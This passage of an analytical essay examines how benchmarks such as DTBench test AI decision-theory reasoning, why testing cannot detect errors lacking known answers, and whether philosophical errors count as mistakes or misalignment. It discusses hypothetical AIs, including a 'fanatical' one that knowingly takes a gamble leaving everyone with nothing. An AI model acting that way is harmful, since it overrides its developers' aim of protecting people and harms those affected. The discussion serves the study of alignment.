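DeepMind's optimism about mistakes relies on engineers finding them through patient testing, which works only if someone can recognise a wrong answer. DTBench shows that this isn't possible for some questions in decision theory. It has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case, and 130 about the model's own attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI leaves the attitude questions out of the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Claude Fable 5's score of 98% therefore shows that it can work out what the theories recommend, but doesn't measure whether it would follow the right one.

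Cooper and colleagues have tried to go further by testing how well models judge arguments. In LMCA, another part of their index, models rate 1,461 arguments on contested questions and are scored on how closely their ratings match those of human experts. The experts don't agree perfectly, so the researchers expect even the best possible ratings to score only about 85 out of 100. A model that noticed a flaw every expert had missed would lose points. The index also tests whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent, but an AI with fanatical beliefs could pass that test if those beliefs were consistent with each other.

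Such tests can still expose careless reasoning, contradictions and answers that change with the wording, and they revealed the shift in Kimi's views. The best model in August 2026 scored 73.6 on the index as a whole, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, so many ordinary errors remain. But engineers can't estimate p, the error rate, on questions where nobody can tell a wrong answer from a correct one. A million tests without a recorded failure would not show that p is low, because nobody would have known to record a wrong answer as a failure.

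### Mistake or misalignment?

The AI that wrongly believed simulated people were conscious made a mistake in the ordinary sense, because it did not foresee the harm. But it was misaligned under DeepMind's strict definition, because the harm came from its own reasoning and training.

The fanatical AI is harder to call mistaken, even in the plain sense, because it knew that its gamble would almost certainly leave everyone with nothing and took it anyway. It was misaligned if its developers wanted it to protect people. If they had deliberately told it to maximise expected value, the mistake was theirs, because the AI did as they asked.

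Carlsmith's view makes it even harder to separate philosophical mistakes from misalignment. If some ethical questions have no objectively correct answer, an AI can only be wrong about them by departing from what people would endorse after reflection. Such an error looks like a failure to share human values, even if the AI sincerely tried to act on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes its decision theory evaluation in the alignment assessment rather than with the capability tests.

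Whether an error is classified as misalignment or as an ordinary mistake affects who works on it. Misalignment researchers mostly look for hidden goals and deception, and the AI in the consciousness example would have neither. If they treated its error as an ordinary mistake, they would leave it to engineers whose tests have no known correct answer to compare it with.
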